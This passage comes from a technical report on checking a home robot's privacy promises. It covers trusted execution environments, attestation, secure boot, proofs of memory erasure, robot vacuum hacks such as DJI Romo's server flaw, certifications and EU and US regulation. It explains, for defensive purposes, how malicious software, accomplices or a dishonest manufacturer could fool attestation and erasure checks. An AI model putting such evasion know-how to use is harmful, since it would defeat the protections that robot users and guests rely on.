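3. When the program finishes, the secure world erases its working stack and locks the memory again.
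4. It signs the code, the model's identity, the public settings, the output and a counter that prevents replay.

The secure world needs 1,523 lines of code for this, compared with 34,865 if the neural-network software were inside it. The researchers tested the design with an image classifier of about 76 KB.

For the bedroom robot, a proof of this kind could show that an approved program had examined a camera image and found nobody in the bed. But π0 takes up about 75,000 times as much memory as the test model. The design also assumes a single-core processor. While the network runs, its memory is open to the normal world, and the design protects it by blocking interrupts so that no other software can use the processor. On a multi-core computer such as the Jetson, software on another core could read the memory unless the designer added another barrier.

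Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's provider is trustworthy. If the provider's program hid part of the image in its output, the proof would still be valid, because the approved program did produce that output.

| System | Tested on | Measured cost | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASMUS | 8 MHz microcontroller | 7 seconds to measure 10 KB | Protected key and clock |
| APEX | 8 MHz microcontroller | Up to 0.9 seconds per proof | Added hardware, no interruptions |
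| TRACES | 110 MHz microcontroller | 12.5 to 268 milliseconds per run | TrustZone, a verifier that replies |
| VECODI | 110 MHz microcontroller | 0.83 milliseconds on a run of 1,161, plus 230 to sign | TrustZone, one core, a trusted model provider |

APEX, TRACES and VECODI all exclude physical attacks.

### A separate security chip for Jetson Thor

In June 2026, the chipmaker Infineon announced that it had integrated its OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672 security chip with Jetson Thor. Unlike NVIDIA's firmware TPM, this chip is physically separate from the main processor, so a flaw in the secure world would not expose its keys. Each robot's maker decides whether to include one.

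A verifier can request a report at any time, but measured boot records the robot's software at start-up. If the robot last restarted three weeks ago and an intruder took over Linux yesterday, today's report would still match the known-good values. Infineon says operators and regulators can verify "at any point in a system's operational life" that the software is genuine and unmodified, but this requires something like ERASMUS in addition to measured boot.

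The chip also depends on the main processor to send it the right hashes. Someone who exploited a flaw in the Jetson's start-up software, like those published in 2026, might run their own code early enough to send the hashes of the genuine software instead of their own. The chip would sign them because it cannot check the processor's memory itself.

Quantum Computing Report says the start-up hashes cover the operating system and the AI model's weights. A verifier could then detect a substituted policy. Programs that load later, including trusted applications, appear in the record only if the maker arranges for them to be measured as they load.

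### From approved code to private data

If all of this works and the phone shows a green tick, the resident knows that the robot loaded software with a certain 32-byte hash. If the software is secret, the resident can tell from the hash at most that it is the same as last week's or the neighbour's, but not where the video goes.

To establish that the program keeps task data inside the boundary and erases it, somebody has to examine its source code. The manufacturer can publish the source or give an independent auditor access. The build must also be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can confirm that the hash on the robot matches the source that was examined. Finally, somebody has to compare the robot's hash with the hash of the examined build regularly and act when they differ.

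Changing a program's settings can change what it does without changing the hash of its code. For example, an approved program may include a support mode that lets a technician watch the video. Unless the attestation report also covers the settings, the auditor has to assume that the manufacturer will use every mode the program allows.

The policy is harder to audit because a neural network has no source code that explains its behavior. Even if the manufacturer published the weights, nobody could read gigabytes of numbers and rule out that the policy hides image data in its joint commands. Auditors would do better to focus on the small program at the boundary that limits and rounds the policy's output. If data can leave only through that program, and it lets through at most 29 bits a second, the limit holds whatever the policy does. Auditors would also have to examine the software that isolates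 the policy, but that is still more realistic than interpreting the weights.

### When the manufacturer is the adversary

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains how a robot's maker controls which software a Jetson Thor will start. The maker burns a hash of up to 16 public keys into the chip's fuses, and software signed with any of the matching private keys can then start the robot. The maker can revoke the first 15 keys. An owner cannot add a key later, because the fused hash covers a fixed set.

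A manufacturer, or a dishonest employee with access to a signing key, could therefore sign an update that records the bedroom, send it to one home, and replace it with the normal software the next day. A government might also order the company to do this. Secure boot would accept both versions. Attestation would produce a different hash for that day, but if the manufacturer runs the verifier, it can add the hash to the known-good list. Such an update could not recover data that the robot had already erased, so it threatens only later tasks.

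A transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to, makes secret updates harder. The robot refuses any update that comes without proof that the update's hash is in the log, so an update meant for one home becomes visible to everybody. The log arranges its entries as a tree of hashes, so a proof for a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Web browsers already use such logs for website certificates.

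Independent witnesses have to check that the log's operator shows everyone the same list. Somebody also needs time to examine each update before robots install it, because a published update can still be harmful. A one-week wait would help, but it would also leave robots exposed during that week to flaws like those in OP-TEE.

The manufacturer could still get around the log during a repair by having a technician connect a cable and install signed start-up software that doesn't check it. An independent verifier could detect this by challenging the robot after every repair. In a hospital, the verifier could be the security department. At home, it could be the resident's phone, using a list of approved hashes from a consumer organisation. If the robot answered challenges from any phone nearby, a guest could check the robot too.

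### Protection against the owner

Critics have long complained that trusted computing protects devices against their owners. In the early 2000s, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, called it "treacherous computing". If a computer can prove to a company which software it runs, the company can refuse to serve owners who change that software.

In VECODI's threat model, the person with the device might try to steal the model. The provider decides how many times the model may run, and the device rejects requests beyond that limit. A robot maker could use the same mechanism to stop the robot from tidying when a subscription ends. If the maker went bankrupt, the owner could not repair a security flaw in the locked software.

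The complaint is weaker for a home robot than for a personal computer, because the robot films people who do not own it. An owner with complete control could install software that secretly records a guest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, once proposed an "owner override" that would let owners make their computers sign false attestation reports, so that companies could not use attestation against them. On a home robot, an owner could use the override to show a guest a false report that hides the recording software.

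A better compromise is to let owners change the software but not falsify the report. The robot would run software that the owner had signed, and a guest's phone would show that nobody had approved it. NVIDIA's design partly allows this. The fused keys control the start-up software as far as the bootloader, which uses a separate set of keys to check what it loads next. A maker could let the owner add a key to that second set and replace Linux without changing the audited software in the secure world.

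The guest would still need to be free to act on the warning, and a cleaner who sees it on a phone in an employer's bedroom may not be able to afford to turn down the job.

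## Proofs that memory was erased

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol that convinces a verifier that a device has overwritten its memory, even if the verifier trusts none of the device's changeable software. It needs no secret in the device, unlike an attestation report, which is only as trustworthy as the secret key that signs it. Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea for cheap wireless sensors in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They mainly wanted to remove malicious software before installing new code, but the same protocol also erases private data.

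### Filling the memory with random data

In the simplest proof of erasure, the verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device stores them and sends them all back. If every bit is correct, the random data must have filled the memory and replaced whatever was there.

Suppose a device has 16 bits of memory and malicious software wants to keep 3 bits of old data. It has room for only 13 of the verifier's bits and must guess the other 3, which works one time in eight. Clever compression does not improve the odds. If the memory has n bits and the software keeps k of them, the rest can be in at most 2^(n−k) different states, while the verifier chose one of 2^n equally likely strings. Therefore

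chance of passing ≤ 2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

Software that keeps 20 bits passes about once in a million attempts, and software that keeps a photograph has almost no chance of passing. But software that keeps a single bit passes half the time, and one bit can record whether anybody was in the bed. Repeating the protocol 20 times would cut the single-bit software's chance of passing to about one in a million, but would take 20 times as long.

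Perito and Tsudik have the device reply with a keyed digest, a short code computed from a key and the random data it received, instead of sending all the data back. The key is the last part of the random data and is at least 128 bits long, so the device must store everything else before it can start computing the digest. With an ordinary hash, the device could update the hash as the data arrived and throw the data away.

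The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The verifier knows how much memory the device has.
- The device has no hidden storage, and nobody has altered its hardware.
- Nobody helps the device. It communicates only with the verifier during the protocol, because an accomplice could otherwise store the random data and compute the digest.
- A small read-only memory holds the routine that receives the data and computes the digest, so malicious software cannot change it.
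- The verifier's random numbers are unpredictable.

The routine also needs some working memory that the random data cannot fill, which was between 200 and 274 bytes in Perito and Tsudik's implementations.

In a test on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, the protocol took about 59 seconds to send the random data and another 28 to 95 seconds to compute the digest, depending on the method. Computing the digest used 1 to 3.5 microjoules per byte, or roughly 0.7 to 2.3 joules for the whole memory. *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) describes the time and energy that such protocols require as considerable and proposes a more efficient one.

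Perito and Tsudik also suggest computing the digest over a random sample of blocks as a shortcut. In their example, the verifier checks 512 of 5,120 blocks, and malicious software occupies 1% of the memory. By their formula, the software escapes detection about 0.6% of the time, although the paper prints 0.06%. Sampling is much less effective at detecting small amounts of private data. A 50 kB photograph in the bedroom robot's 128 GB would almost always escape a check of 512 blocks.

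### Filling it from a short seed

Later protocols reduce the traffic by sending a short random seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. The computation follows a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node v gets a label

L(v) = h(v, L(v₁), …, L(v_d))

where h is a hash function that depends on the seed, and v₁ to v_d are the nodes with arrows leading to v. The device therefore cannot compute a label until it has the earlier labels that feed into it.

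A dishonest device could delete some labels and recompute them when the verifier asks for them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, prevent this with a graph that still has many long paths after losing many of its nodes. If the device should store 100 labels but stores only 90, at least 10 of the 100 will each take a long chain of hashes to recompute, so a time limit on each answer exposes the device. The device can build the labels almost entirely within the space they will finally occupy, so little memory is left unfilled.

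Of the earlier graph protocols, one from 2011 needs computation that grows with the square of the memory size, and a faster one from 2014 guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### An accomplice outside the device

The assumption that nobody helps the device during the proof is hard to enforce. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming other radio signals, but Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands.

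Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol can work if an accomplice may be in the same place as the device. The dishonest device gives the accomplice all its keys, and the accomplice sends every message the device should have sent, at the right times. The verifier accepts the result, although the device has stored nothing new.

Requiring the accomplice to be farther away helps only if the verifier checks the distance. Trujillo-Rasua analysed a variant of SPEED, a protocol in which the device measures its distance from the verifier before agreeing to a wipe. A compromised device could still give its key to a distant accomplice, who would complete the protocol for it. One accomplice could do this for many devices.

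The remedy is for the verifier to time the answers. If an answer arrives within time Δ, the sender can be no farther away than

d = cΔ/2

where c is the speed of the signal. Trujillo-Rasua proved that a timed protocol has no logical flaw if every accomplice is at least this far away. With radio signals and a limit of one millisecond, d is 150 kilometres. Excluding an accomplice three metres away, in the hall cupboard, would need a limit of 20 nanoseconds.

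Bursuc and colleagues replace the fixed distance with a more practical condition, which is that communication with the accomplice must be too slow to fit within one timed round. The accomplice can have unlimited computing power and may help before and between the rounds. In each round, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen piece of the stored data. Apart from a negligible term, the chance of cheating successfully is at most

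(share of the memory filled)^(number of rounds)

For example, if malicious software keeps 6 KB of a 100 KB memory, 112 rounds reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand. The table applies the same standard to the bedroom robot.

| What the software keeps | Share of 128 GB | Rounds needed | Time at 1 ms a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, 600 MB | 0.47% | 1,500 | 1.5 seconds |
| Features, joint commands, map and log, 100 MB | 0.08% | 8,800 | 9 seconds |
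| Map only, 8 MB | 0.006% | 110,000 | Nearly 2 minutes |
| One photograph, 50 kB | 0.00004% | 18 million | 5 hours |

Bursuc and colleagues estimate that 128 rounds over Bluetooth take about 10 seconds. At that speed, the map alone would take 2.4 hours. Timed rounds are therefore likely to catch software that keeps a video but will probably miss software that keeps a single picture. Perito and Tsudik's digest covers every bit, but it requires complete isolation.

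For the graph protocols, this bound also assumes that the malicious software never guesses labels. The proven bound for software that does guess is looser. With 32-byte labels, it would give no guarantee on the bedroom robot unless the software kept roughly 24 GB. Bursuc and colleagues leave closing the gap between the two bounds to future work.

### What the 2025 evaluation found

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The timed protocols ran 71 rounds, which gives a device at most a one in a thousand chance of keeping more than 10% of its memory unerased. The times below are for the fastest hash function in each case.

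| Protocol | Share erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data and digest (2010) | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li's version (2015) | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Graph (2011) | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Graph (2014) | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Random data, timed (2024) | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Graph, timed (2024) | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
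| Lighter graph, timed (2024) | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best in every case. Sending random data was fastest on the two slower chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module. The graph protocols did better on the CC2652, which has a faster processor but had to pass every message through a more elaborate Bluetooth system. For high security, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend the 2011 protocol for most devices with small memories. For large memories, they recommend the lighter timed graph if communication is slow and timed random data if it is fast. The lighter graph was the only protocol that did not do poorly on any of their criteria.

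Speed also depended on the hash function. On the CC2652, filling 8 KB with the full timed graph took 2.1 seconds with the chip's built-in hash hardware and 60 seconds with Ascon, a hash function designed for small devices.

These results are a weak guide to a robot's computer. The researchers erased only a fixed block of at most 8 KB, and the bedroom robot has 16 million times that much memory. The researchers also did not measure energy use.

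### The same protocols on the bedroom robot

Sending 128 GB of random data over a one-gigabit link takes about 17 minutes. The verifier does not need to store the data. It can generate the data from a secret seed and, because it knows the key from the start, compute the expected digest as it sends.

A seed-based protocol needs almost no traffic but far more computation. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey applied the Bursuc protocol to large AI computers. Filling 130 GiB, slightly more than the robot's memory, required about 9.1 trillion hashes, because most labels are used only to compute others. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, this would take 61 hours. Splitting the memory into chunks with smaller graphs and processing them in parallel is much faster. For one tray of a GB200, a much larger NVIDIA server system, samdorey estimates 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

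Bursuc and colleagues give a formula for the number of hashes. The table applies it to the robot, assuming that all the robot's processor cores together compute 500 million hashes a second.

| How the robot fills 128 GB | Hashes per stored label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, 1-gigabit link | – | 17 minutes |
| Random data, 10-gigabit link | – | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| Lighter graph, chains of 16 hashes | 46 | 6 minutes |
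| Chunks, chains of 65,536 hashes | 550 | 73 minutes |
| One graph for the whole memory | 2,118 | 4 hours 42 minutes |

The six-minute option is insecure on a computer this fast. At the speed samdorey measured, a processor can recompute a chain of 16 hashes in less than half a microsecond, and about 40,900 hashes in a one-millisecond round. The chains therefore need more than about 40,900 hashes, which leaves the 73-minute option. A phone on Wi-Fi would have to allow more time per round, so it would need even longer chains. For the bedroom robot, sending random data by cable is simpler and faster.

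With either method, the robot has to stop working and clear nearly all its software from memory, including Linux and the policy. In a test on a Raspberry Pi 5, samdorey loaded a stripped-down operating system over the network and ran the erasure program inside its kernel. This wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. The remaining memory, up to about 100 MB, could hold all the features, joint commands, maps and logs from a tidy-up. On the robot, the erasure program would also have to overwrite the camera frames in the secure world's memory.

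While the verifier checks the memory, every other place that can store data must also be full. Otherwise, malicious software could move the frames to the drive during the check and move them back afterwards. samdorey found that filling a 1 TB drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes, because the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB. Even a full flash drive may keep old data in its spare cells. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes random, timed challenges to data stored in a graphics processor's memory. This method has a similar problem, because moving the data elsewhere invalidates its timing assumptions.

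This kind of proof is too slow to run after every tidy-up. It could make sense when the owner sells the robot or a hospital moves it to another ward, especially if the robot has no storage drive and boots over a network.

### The attested alternative

In an attested wipe, the robot overwrites its own memory and its security hardware signs a report. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) builds proofs of erasure for small microcontrollers on formally verified attestation. According to the abstract in CPS-VO, an online archive for research on computer-controlled machines, a combined proof of update, erasure and reset needs 0.4% more hardware and takes some hundreds of milliseconds.

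The bedroom robot could overwrite its memory in about half a second at best, and a small program in the secure world could skip any region that must be kept, such as the memory that holds Linux. If the verifier also needs a measurement of the blank memory, the robot must then read all of it. Erasing memory this way is much more practical than filling it from outside, but it requires trusting a key and a program.

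| | Random data and digest | Seed and timed rounds | Attested wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the robot | None | None | Needed, and must stay secret |
| Wipe program | Cannot cheat if the other assumptions hold | Cannot cheat if the other assumptions hold | Must be correct and cover every region |
| Outside help | Must be impossible | Must be slower than a round | Useless without the key |
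| Memory size and hardware | Verifier must know them | Verifier must know them, and the robot's hashing speed | Verifier trusts the hardware's maker |

NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors show why the choice of regions matters. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the memory manager splits a large area into chunks and sends a security engine a signed command to erase each one. The signatures stop others from tampering with the commands, but they do not help if the manager leaves out a chunk. The bedroom robot's processor apparently lacks this confidential mode, so its maker would have to build an equivalent.

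None of these methods protects against recovery of the old data in a laboratory. Bursuc and colleagues state that a proof of secure erasure is not a tool for preventing such recovery, because it shows only that the device filled its memory with new data.

### Why no proof can rule out a copy

A proof that a robot's memory was erased cannot show whether the robot sent data elsewhere first, however good the protocol is. Suppose two identical robots tidy identical bedrooms, and only one sends its video to a server. Both then fill their memories with the same random data from the verifier and return the correct digest. Their memories and proofs are now identical, so a verifier that sees only the proof cannot tell which robot sent the video.

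This limits what the proof contributes to each premise of the privacy promise:

- Containment: the proof gives no evidence about what left the robot before the protocol started. An accomplice who has a copy could even send it back afterwards.
- Memory only: the proof covers the memories on the verifier's list. It does not show that the robot never wrote to a drive, or that there is no memory missing from the list.
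- Erasure: the proof shows that the old data has gone from the listed memories by a certain moment, with the error rates above. It does not show that the robot erased the data on time, since the frames might have stayed there for three weeks.
- Verification: an outsider can check the digest alone, but not the assumptions behind it. A manufacturer could fit 256 GB, declare 128 GB and hide recordings in the other half.

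A proof of secure erasure is therefore strongest against malicious software on hardware that somebody has already inspected, and weak against a dishonest manufacturer.

To rule out copies, a verifier needs evidence from the whole time the robot held the data. Designers of checks on AI data centres have reached a similar conclusion. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines memory wiping with taps on the network cables, physical monitoring and an account of the computing resources used. The operator gives the verifier signed hashes of the recorded evidence, and the verifier can later demand that a random part of the underlying data be checked in a secure environment.

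For the bedroom robot, an independent laboratory would have to open sample robots and list every chip that can store data and every radio that can send it. Before the camera turned on, the robot would have to prove that only the secure world could read the camera's data, and that protection would have to last until the wipe. A device outside the manufacturer's control, such as the home router, could record how much data the robot sent. It would miss anything sent through a hidden mobile-phone modem, which is one reason to inspect the hardware. If the router counted 5 MB during the tidy-up, the robot could not have sent the 600 MB video over the home network, but it could have sent a hundred photographs.

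## How robot makers' privacy promises can be checked

Measuring the data a robot sends, or opening the robot up in a laboratory, is most useful when the maker has made a specific promise to check the results against. DJI, the Chinese drone company that also sells the Romo robot vacuum, has made several such promises. 1X, which sells a humanoid home robot called NEO, has published much vaguer documents.

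### What DJI and 1X promise

According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, a Romo in Local Data Mode "processes all data locally, without uploading video or map data online". *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that this mode arrived in October 2026, for the newer Romo 2 only, and that navigation and obstacle avoidance still work offline. The mode promises containment but not memory-only processing, because the robot still stores the data. Owners can delete footage at any time or have the system clear it every 14 days. If the bedroom robot kept compressed video of one tidy-up a day under the same rule, it would hold up to 14 recordings, or about 8.4 GB.

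Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* describes Local Data Mode as cutting the DJI Home app's internet connection. The app runs on the owner's phone, but the robot has its own network connection, so anyone testing this mode should monitor traffic from both.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists contact details, payments and browsing data, but not footage from the robot. It sets no fixed retention period, and one criterion for how long 1X keeps data is the company's "business interest in keeping such information". 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) leave the details to Terms of Sale that buyers see when they purchase the robot. Under those terms, information on 1X's website is not a warranty that the product will match it, so a privacy claim on the site may have little contractual force.

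| Premise | DJI, for the Romo | 1X, for NEO, in the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No upload of video or maps in Local Data Mode; remote viewing only with the owner's consent | No promise about robot footage |
| Memory only | No promise | No promise |
| Erasure | On request, or every 14 days | On request where the law gives that right |
| Verification | Certificates and a penetration test | No promise |

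Neither company names a TEE or offers attestation in these documents, whereas Apple at least names the Secure Exclaves that protect HomeView's camera data.

### What went wrong, and whether a TEE would have helped

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. His own vacuum's credentials also gave him access to live video, sound and maps from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. DJI later paid him $30,000, according to 商傳媒's *大疆機器人吸塵器爆嚴重漏洞 數千家庭恐遭遠端監控* (2026).

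According to DroneXL (2026), the robots sent their messages through a broker, a server that sorts messages by topic and forwards them to subscribers. DJI's broker checked that a user was genuine but not which topics that user was allowed to read, so Azdoufal could subscribe to every robot's messages. His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI had encrypted the connection between each robot and the server, but the server then passed on readable data. The Romo stored maps locally, but Azdoufal could still generate floor plans of other people's homes.

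DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the flaw itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customer data. DJI released fixes on 8 and 10 February. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the problem was already fixed. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots were still reporting to him, including the journalist's own.

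A TEE on the robot would not have prevented this by itself. DJI let owners watch live video remotely, so the video had to leave the robot, and the server sent it to the wrong person. A wipe at the end of the task would have come too late. The robot's secure world could have encrypted the video under a key that only the owner's phone held, so strangers would have received unreadable data. DJI now advertises "end-to-end encryption", which would achieve this if the two ends are the robot and the phone, but its page does not specify them. The robot would also need to check that each command came from the owner's phone, or a stranger could still turn on the microphone.

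Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum and used it to control another, including the camera on models that have one. He also obtained its stored map and Wi-Fi password. Shark's maker fixed the problem in its cloud service in July 2026.

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the computer that runs the movement, cameras and speakers of Unitree's G1 humanoid. He did this from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. Unitree's September firmware reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not confirmed this.

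In an older case, the people who shared the images had permission to see them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in private online groups. iRobot had sent the images to a data-labelling company, and some of that company's workers shared them. iRobot said the people using the test robots had agreed to the data collection.

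| Case | Would a TEE have helped? | Would a wipe have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Only with encryption that the server could not undo | Not for live video |
| Shark vacuums | Only if the robot also rejected commands from strangers | Not for live video, or for a map the owner wants to keep |
| Unitree G1 | Yes for video, if only the secure world could reach the camera | Yes, for earlier recordings |
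| iRobot test images | No, because iRobot collected them on purpose | No, because the copies were elsewhere |

TEEs are designed to protect against attacks like the one on the G1, in which the intruder has full control of the main operating system. The other three failures occurred after the data had left the robot, or in the servers that control access to it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, places the flow of private data from robot fleets in a separate "cloud–edge and data" layer, which a TEE on the robot does not cover.

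Published flaws suggest that makers should worry about remote intruders first. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports figures from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026, covering robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of its 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Among 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of those 255 had a confirmed fix. These figures partly reflect what researchers choose to look for, since attacks on memory chips take more work to find.

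### Checks that outsiders can make

The easiest check is to disconnect the robot from the internet. If it still tidies the bedroom, its perception and control do not need the cloud. It could still save the video and send it later, so the tester should reconnect it and measure how much it uploads. This would reveal a full recording but could miss a few photographs.

Anyone who controls the router can see when the robot sends data, how much it sends and where, even if the data is encrypted. A tester could run the same bedroom tidy-up repeatedly, with and without a person in the bed. If the robot consistently sends more when someone is there, its traffic depends on what it sees. If the amounts match, the robot may still be leaking data in messages of a fixed size.

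Researchers can test the erasure promise directly by opening up used devices. In 2021, Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir reported on 86 used Amazon Echo Dot speakers. The previous owners had not reset 61% of them. Even after a factory reset, the flash memory still held old passwords and account tokens, because the controller had kept old copies and the data was not encrypted. The same could happen in a robot with similar storage.

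To test a promise that a robot erases its data, an examiner could, for example, hang a poster with an unusual pattern in the bedroom, let the robot tidy the room and erase its data, then remove the storage chip and search it for the pattern. Finding the pattern would disprove the promise, but not finding it would be weaker evidence that the promise was kept, especially if the drive is encrypted, because the examiner would also have to show that no copy of the key survived.

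Code audits can find problems before any data leaks, but only in the parts the auditor examines. Local Data Mode began on DJI's drones, and DJI reported in 2020 that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and two US government departments had reviewed a government version with the mode permanently on. DroneXL notes that independent reviews of DJI's drone hardware found no unexpected data transmission. None of these reviews showed whether the Romo's servers would prevent one customer from seeing another's video.

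AI is making audits cheaper. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints. They also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and its developers have fixed it. Auditors could use such models to check a robot's security hardware as well as its software. Attackers can also use them to find flaws, so a year-old audit may be weak evidence that a robot is safe now.

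Certification gives buyers a simple label, but the Romo shows its limits. DJI lists three certifications that the robot already had when the company responded to the server flaw, and all three dated from 2025:

- ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer devices, which covers matters such as default passwords and software updates.
- EN 18031, a European standard that covers network protection and personal data.
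- UL Solutions' Diamond rating, which involves penetration tests and an audit of the compiled code.

In 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD tried to break into the Romo P2 and the DJI Home app. DJI reports that TÜV SÜD found no flaws of medium risk or higher. This is useful evidence about the device and the app, but the description of the test does not mention the servers, where the February flaw was. A buyer should ask whether a certificate covers the servers and whether the laboratory tried to recover deleted recordings.

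Comparative tests are more useful for choosing between products. Malwarebytes mentions one in which vacuums from Samsung and LG did well, while three Chinese models had serious flaws. One, Dreame's X50 Ultra, let someone turn on its camera remotely.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can obtain evidence that a householder cannot. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, requires makers of connected products to protect the confidentiality of data, limit what they collect, and let users remove all their data permanently, securely and easily. The Act also covers a maker's remote servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions, so it would probably cover a message broker like the Romo's.

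Under the Act, authorities can demand internal documents about a product's design and development if needed to assess its compliance. They could ask how a robot erases its data and request the test results. But the Act doesn't require a TEE or attestation, and makers of most products can assess their own compliance.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and give a first warning within 24 hours. This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A discovery like Azdoufal's might not qualify, because he reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

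Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer-protection law, courts or authorities can require a company to provide evidence for a factual claim in its advertising. A maker that advertises "processed in memory only" could therefore have to show that its robot writes no task data to storage.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy. In 2023, it accused the camera maker Ring of giving employees and contractors access to customers' private videos. The FTC said one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos, along with models and algorithms derived from them. A similar order against a robot maker could require it to delete both bedroom recordings and any control policy trained on them.

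Another US rule depends on where a robot is made. 商傳媒 reports that on 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of restricted equipment. The definition covers mobile, remotely operable robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg), have sensors and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and run software for functions such as navigation or data collection. New foreign models need special approval. The rule offers little direct protection for privacy because it applies regardless of how well a robot contains its data, and an American robot that uploads every frame is exempt.

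### Remote operators and visitors

Some home robots need a human operator who can view their camera feed. Fortune (2025) reports that 1X's NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated chores such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras.

In this arrangement, video leaves the robot because the operator needs it. A TEE could check the operator's identity, blur faces before sending the video and end the session on time. It could not stop the operator from remembering a letter on the bedside table or filming the headset's display with a phone. The wipe would clear the robot's memory but not the company's computers. Ynet News' *NEO* reports that 1X sees this mix of human and machine work as the fastest route to full autonomy. That gives the company a reason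 to keep session data for training.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a reader poll with 870 responses. Only 48 readers were happy to have the robot train in their home, while 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. The largest group, 409, was unsure but still liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence about the wider public.

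Visitors have even less say than owners. 1X's pre-order terms define "you" as the person who places the order. DJI promises that remote viewing requires "your explicit consent", but the customer gives that consent through the app, and a guest may know nothing about it. The requirement doesn't stop an owner from spying on a guest.

A guest who feels free to object could ask the owner to cover the lens or keep the robot out of the room. The guest can check either measure without understanding the software. An indicator light helps only if the owner cannot disable it and the guest knows what it means.

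### What traffic and movements reveal

A robot's network traffic can reveal what happens in a home even when it is encrypted. In 2017, Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster examined the encrypted traffic of four smart-home devices and found that changes in sending rates revealed people's activities. A sleep monitor's traffic, for instance, showed when its user went to bed and got up.

Robots have the same problem. In 2022, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja used a neural network to identify a robot's movements from its encrypted traffic. They were right about 60% of the time at first, and almost always under more realistic network conditions. Someone monitoring a remotely operated home robot's connection might learn whether the robot is making a bed or helping a person get out of bed.

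The usual defence is to send data at a constant rate and fill the gaps with meaningless data. This takes little bandwidth for a robot that reports one short event a second. But the bedroom robot would have to send 4 megabits a second all day, or about 43 GB a day, to hide when an operator is watching. Sending padded video only during sessions at fixed times uses less data, and it hides what the robot is doing but not that a session is taking place.

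The robot's work also leaves evidence in the room. If it moves a box of medicine from the bed to the table, or sorts open letters into a neat pile, anyone who comes in can tell what it found, even after its memory has been erased. The owner could tell the robot to leave medicines and papers alone, but then it would have to recognise them, and a pile of papers in the middle of a tidy floor would still attract attention.

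### SPINE, a privacy framework for the whole robot

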